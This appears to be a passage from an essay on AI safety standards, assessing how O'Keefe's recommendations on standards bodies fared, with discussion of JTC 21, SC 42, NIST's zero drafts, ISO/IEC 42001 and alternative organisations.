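But perplexity doesn't measure everything that makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, can make the model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would not stop developers from making models more capable in this way.

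A developer could easily game the measure by spreading the model's probabilities more evenly across possible next tokens while keeping its first choice the same. The model would still pick the same word each time, but its higher perplexity would make it appear weaker.

So an SSO could make every lab calculate perplexity identically and still have standardised the wrong quantity.

### What committees could standardise now

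The best candidates for standards concern how companies operate, which changes more slowly than their models. A committee could specify who has the authority to stop a release, what resources the safety staff need, how employees can report violations without retaliation, and which incidents the company must disclose. It could also require companies to reassess risk after safeguards are in place. For information security, it could build on an established standard, ISO/IEC 27001. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models shows that such rules can be written for frontier developers.

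Tests of dangerous abilities are partly ready to be standardized. A standard could require developers to report which version of a model they tested, what tools it had, how many attempts it made and whether the testers were independent. Specialists should keep the tests and pass marks in separate documents that they can revise quickly. Clymer's proposed rule in *Safety standards* would need a stable document for the security audits and a frequently revised one for the test of self-replication.

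Researchers don't yet have a test showing that a very capable model will reliably act as its developers intend, so no committee can standardise one. Committees may still be able to make use of the lack of a test. One member of JTC 21 argued in an online discussion that when experts know a technology makes a system wildly unpredictable, they usually agree fairly quickly that they can't define any method for verifying its safety. The system then has no way to pass. Under a voluntary standard, its developer could still release it without claiming compliance. The committee's conclusion would block the release only if the law required evidence of safety first.

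## What the post recommends and what has been done since

In *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, O'Keefe recommends that AI safety experts take part in existing SSOs, and lists safety practices that might be worth turning into standards. Cihon supported both ideas in the comments and thought a new SSO devoted to AI safety could also make sense. Since August 2022, people have tried something close to all three ideas. The results are the best available test of O'Keefe's fourth premise, that existing SSOs would not deal with the dangers specific to transformative AI if left to themselves.

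### The cost of researchers' time

Cihon agreed with O'Keefe's warning, in footnote 14, about the demands on researchers' time. He suggested that AI labs copy large companies in other industries, which employ a person or team to follow what SSOs are working on. When a committee takes up a subject that the company's researchers understand, the standards staff might invite one of them to a single meeting, or pass a draft submission around the company for comments. This takes an afternoon of the researcher's time and leaves the standards staff to learn the committee's procedures, which can take many months.

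The arrangement works only if the standards staff know enough about AI to recognise when they need a researcher's help. Committees negotiate a standard's wording over many meetings, and someone who doesn't understand how developers test models could concede an important point without noticing.

It's unclear how many labs have followed this advice. Roberts and Ziosi found OpenAI and several other leading companies largely absent from SSOs in 2025. Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy, Owen Larter, discusses how SSOs work and how standards relate to the EU's AI Act in the CSIS podcast episode *A Crash Course on AI Standards with Google DeepMind's Owen Larter*. So at least one lab has a senior person who knows the subject, but that is little evidence of how many of its staff work on it.

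If only the labs hire standards staff, they will also have more say over the text of the standards. Bryson (2023), in *More Skeptical About Standards (and value-aligned design and AI non-exceptionalism)*, worried that standards are too often used for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to constrain them. Bryson knows the field, having earlier co-written a much-cited article on ethical standards for AI. A lab's standards team could bring safety knowledge to a committee, or it could use its access to weaken a draft. Cihon wanted participants to publish their submissions, which would help outsiders see which of these a team was doing.

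Non-profits have a harder time taking part at all. The European Commission's request to JTC 21 said that the process must include adequate expertise on fundamental rights and represent other public interests. But most of the experts the Ada Lovelace Institute consulted said that civil society faces prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation. A funder who accepts O'Keefe's conclusion may therefore do better to pay for a few specialists outside the companies than to ask researchers to volunteer.

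### Safety specialists at NIST and in JTC 21

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a lot of voluntary guidance, but most of these publications are not standards in O'Keefe's sense. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) distinguishes guidance from standards using ISO's definition of a standard, which requires consensus and approval by a recognised body. NIST can write guidance without getting competing companies to agree on it.

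In 2022 NIST was preparing its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Tony Barrett, a risk researcher, and several colleagues, including two from the University of California, Berkeley, drafted text about catastrophic risks that NIST could copy into it. They wanted organisations to consider such risks when deciding how broadly and how far ahead to look for harm. They also asked NIST to write later guidance for increasingly general-purpose AI, which could, for example, have developers increase training computing power only in steps and test the model for unexpected abilities after each one. The group thought NIST would need more time to work out how to measure other things, such as a system's potential to improve itself.

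Barrett's group also described how NIST's guidance could influence companies even if no regulator adopts it. Courts and insurers may expect a company to show that it took reasonable care, and following the guidance can help it do so. Companies already use NIST's cybersecurity framework this way.

NIST published the framework in January 2023. If catastrophic risks are present, it advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying the system until they can manage those risks sufficiently. That is close to what Barrett's group wanted, though NIST consulted many others and the group may not have been decisive. The framework also lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. A commenter under O'Keefe's post, who was working with NIST for a master's dissertation, said that NIST was short of resources and would probably put a lot of weight on well-researched examples of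 good practice, which is one reason a small group might have influence there.

Cihon recommended prioritizing CEN and CENELEC in Europe. He thought companies might use these bodies' standards outside the EU even if other countries didn't copy the AI Act.

James Gealy has done roughly this. Gealy leads work on standards at SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies how to model AI risks, and co-edits JTC 21's standard on risk management, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). Before this, Gealy spent fifteen years as an electrical engineer testing and operating spacecraft, so the work gained someone with experience of managing risk and did not take a researcher away from alignment. Cihon made the suggestion to labs, but SaferAI has shown that a non-profit can do it too.

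The results are still modest. The risk management draft was late. JTC 21 wrote it to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, not to address more extreme risks. It may still influence how companies manage those risks.

In a discussion of Holden Karnofsky's request for case studies of standards in other industries, one commenter wanted examples from fields where experts did not know how to verify safety. In the same discussion, the JTC 21 member argued that a committee can refuse to define a test for a wildly unpredictable system. The member added that a company unable to comply with the standard would still have other legal options under the AI Act, though all of them would involve some expert scrutiny. A committee's failure to agree would therefore make a system harder to sell in the EU but would not automatically ban it.

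Another commenter suggested studying PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle card payments. The comparison is useful because thieves adapt to whatever protections a business uses. In the commenter's experience, though, businesses responded to the requirements by paying another company to take over the risky parts. A frontier developer can't do that with the model it is building.

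### Turning safety practices into standards

SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, is working on a document close to what O'Keefe had in mind. The document, ISO/IEC 42119-8, will cover benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI. In red teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave. Gealy is the editor, and the consortium MLCommons is contributing its experience of designing benchmarks. MLCommons says the central question is what makes a benchmark useful, including how to keep it relevant as models improve. A good answer would make safety tests more reliable, but it wouldn't settle which abilities are too dangerous to release.

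Z/Yen also reports that Gealy is leading a "preliminary work item" in SC 42 on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. A preliminary work item is a subject that an ISO committee explores before approving a project to write a standard. If the work follows ISO's usual timetable, a finished standard is years away.

NIST has been trying to shorten the process. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which it prepares with public input before any SSO starts work. Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST picks a topic, releases an outline or concept note, collects comments, releases a draft, and then submits the text to an SSO at an advanced stage. The committee still has to reach consensus, but it starts from an existing draft. People who could never spend years on a committee can also comment.

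The pilot covers testing and documentation (what a developer should tell the public about its models and datasets), two of the four topics that NIST first offered. NIST left out shared terms for describing AI systems and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as fake images.

NIST released the documentation draft in July 2026, 16 months after the project began. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) calls it the first document in the pilot and gives 16 September as the deadline for comments. No SSO had received the text by the time of its release. So far, the pilot has done more to widen participation than to speed up standards development, though a zero draft could still save time if it leaves a committee with fewer arguments to settle.

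The testing draft matters more for O'Keefe's purposes. NIST plans to submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in SC 42. The draft will give organisations a general framework for planning tests around requirements they define themselves, and NIST says it will not focus on specific methods. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon could use the framework to state the question clearly and choose a suitable kind of test. The framework wouldn't supply the test or specify what result should stop a release.

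That limit is sensible because test methods change quickly and the document is meant to last several years, but it leaves the hardest decisions with the developer. In the comments under O'Keefe's post, Krier had made the more concrete suggestion of taking three real uses of AI and working out what a desirable standard would look like for each. Krier thought safety researchers and people building more capable systems could do this together, perhaps with a regulator's help.

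NIST continues to publish its own guidance alongside the zero drafts. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft on how to put together an evaluation for a particular use of AI, with comments open until 6 October 2026. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

### Candidates for a dedicated body

Cihon imagined an SSO for AI safety that would draw on people concerned about alignment. He suggested setting it up through the Joint Development Foundation, which gives groups a ready-made legal structure for writing standards. Several organisations now do part of what such an SSO would do.

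The Frontier Model Forum has the closest ties to the AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models, and it publishes guidance on subjects such as safety frameworks and testing. Its members know the technology better than almost any committee, but they are also the companies that a standard would constrain, and outsiders have no vote.

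MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, is broader and develops open benchmarks, including AILuminate for safety. Outsiders can contribute through its working groups without going through ISO's formal process. MLCommons has chosen to feed its work into SC 42 rather than compete with it. Two other documents in the same ISO/IEC series on testing, 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples, which gives the benchmarks more prominence but doesn't oblige anyone to use them.

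Government AI safety institutes have an advantage in that they don't sell models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes three ways for them to cooperate on safety standards, each involving a different group of countries. But governments can change what an institute works on. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the focus areas of the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. The security work overlaps with O'Keefe's concerns, but the list doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

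| Organisation | Who decides | What it produces | Main difference from an SSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier developers | Guidance on safety practices | No balance between developers and other interests |
| MLCommons | Members of a consortium | Benchmarks and datasets | Supplies tests that standards can cite |
| AI safety institutes | Governments | Model tests and guidance | Can publish without consensus among outside parties |

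If Cihon's dedicated SSO were made up mostly of people worried about alignment, it might agree on a strong text fairly quickly. But it would lack the balance of interests that Circular A-119 requires, so US agencies might refuse to treat the result as a consensus standard. If it admitted enough other participants to meet that requirement, it would face many of the disagreements that slow ISO down. It could still be useful for preparing drafts for ISO, much as NIST does with its zero drafts.

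### Whether SSOs would have neglected severe risks

Before O'Keefe wrote, four research groups concerned with the effects of technology (FHI, FLI, CLTC and CFI) had sent NIST a submission that cites Cihon's report. They argued that the market did not reflect the need for AI safety standards and predicted that nobody would meet this need without more government involvement. This is plausible because companies mostly pay for standards that help them sell things. A bank that buys AI software wants to know whether it protects customer data, but few buyers ask whether the developer has reduced the chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

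ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a good example of what SSOs have produced. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep improving its procedures. The organisation must also consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, and manage its data and suppliers. A frontier developer could use this process to deal with biological weapons or loss of control. But the standard doesn't set a level of ability at which a developer must stop, or require tests for particular dangerous abilities, so a company could obtain a certificate without ever having looked for them.

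SC 42 is also developing ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to implementing 42001. MLCommons wants the guide to show how companies can use benchmarks throughout a system's life, rather than only right before release. That would make testing more regular, though companies would still choose what to test for.

The gap is wider for AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Keynote for ANSI Innovation Summit*, Schlenoff said in 2026 that no consensus standards for agents existed yet, and that approaches designed for older predictive systems were "brittle" when applied to agents. Companies were already selling agents to the public by then. Worries about losing control of AI also apply most to agents, since they can act without a person approving each step.

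This doesn't prove that SSOs overlook severe risks in particular. Pouget and Zuhdi judged in 2024 that AI standards in general were incomplete and immature compared with those in similar industries. Committees were late on many subjects, including ones with obvious commercial value. Some of the missing work on severe risks might have come later.

SC 42's recent projects are mixed evidence for O'Keefe's case. Businesses have commercial reasons to want red teaming, such as preventing chatbots from insulting customers, so the committee would probably have produced something like ISO/IEC 42119-8 anyway. The preliminary work on the safety of AI models is better evidence for his case. SC 42 dates from 2017, and a specialist from an AI safety organisation was leading that work in 2026. Someone else might have proposed it eventually, but it looks like the kind of contribution O'Keefe hoped for.

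Governments may struggle to notice what a standard leaves out. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were for risks from frontier AI. Most were relatively strong on institutions but weaker on technical evaluation and on checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A government without its own testers must rely more on what standards committees produce.

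### How much of this followed from the post

Most of this work fits O'Keefe's recommendations, but there is little sign that he caused it. Barrett's project was already under way, and a commenter on the post described it as an "existing effort". JTC 21 was responding to a European law. The CSET workshops of autumn 2022 studied earlier standards in several industries to draw lessons for AI. They came soon after the post, but that doesn't show that the post influenced them.

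The clearest signs of the post's influence are in education and research. BlueDot Impact put the post on a reading list. The Institute for Law & AI's survey of ways to influence AI governance included expert participation in SSOs and the standardisation of safety practices. Since O'Keefe went on to work at the institute, the survey is weak evidence that he had persuaded people outside his own circle. The ideas had also been circulating for some time, and Cihon (2019) thanked O'Keefe for comments on an earlier version of *Standards for AI Governance*.

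The post may have had effects that left no record. A reader might have joined a national standards committee, or a funder might have favored an application, because of the post. Cihon acknowledged that even the effect of taking part in a committee is hard to measure. If participants published their submissions, as he proposed, researchers could compare them with the finished standards to see which suggestions were adopted.
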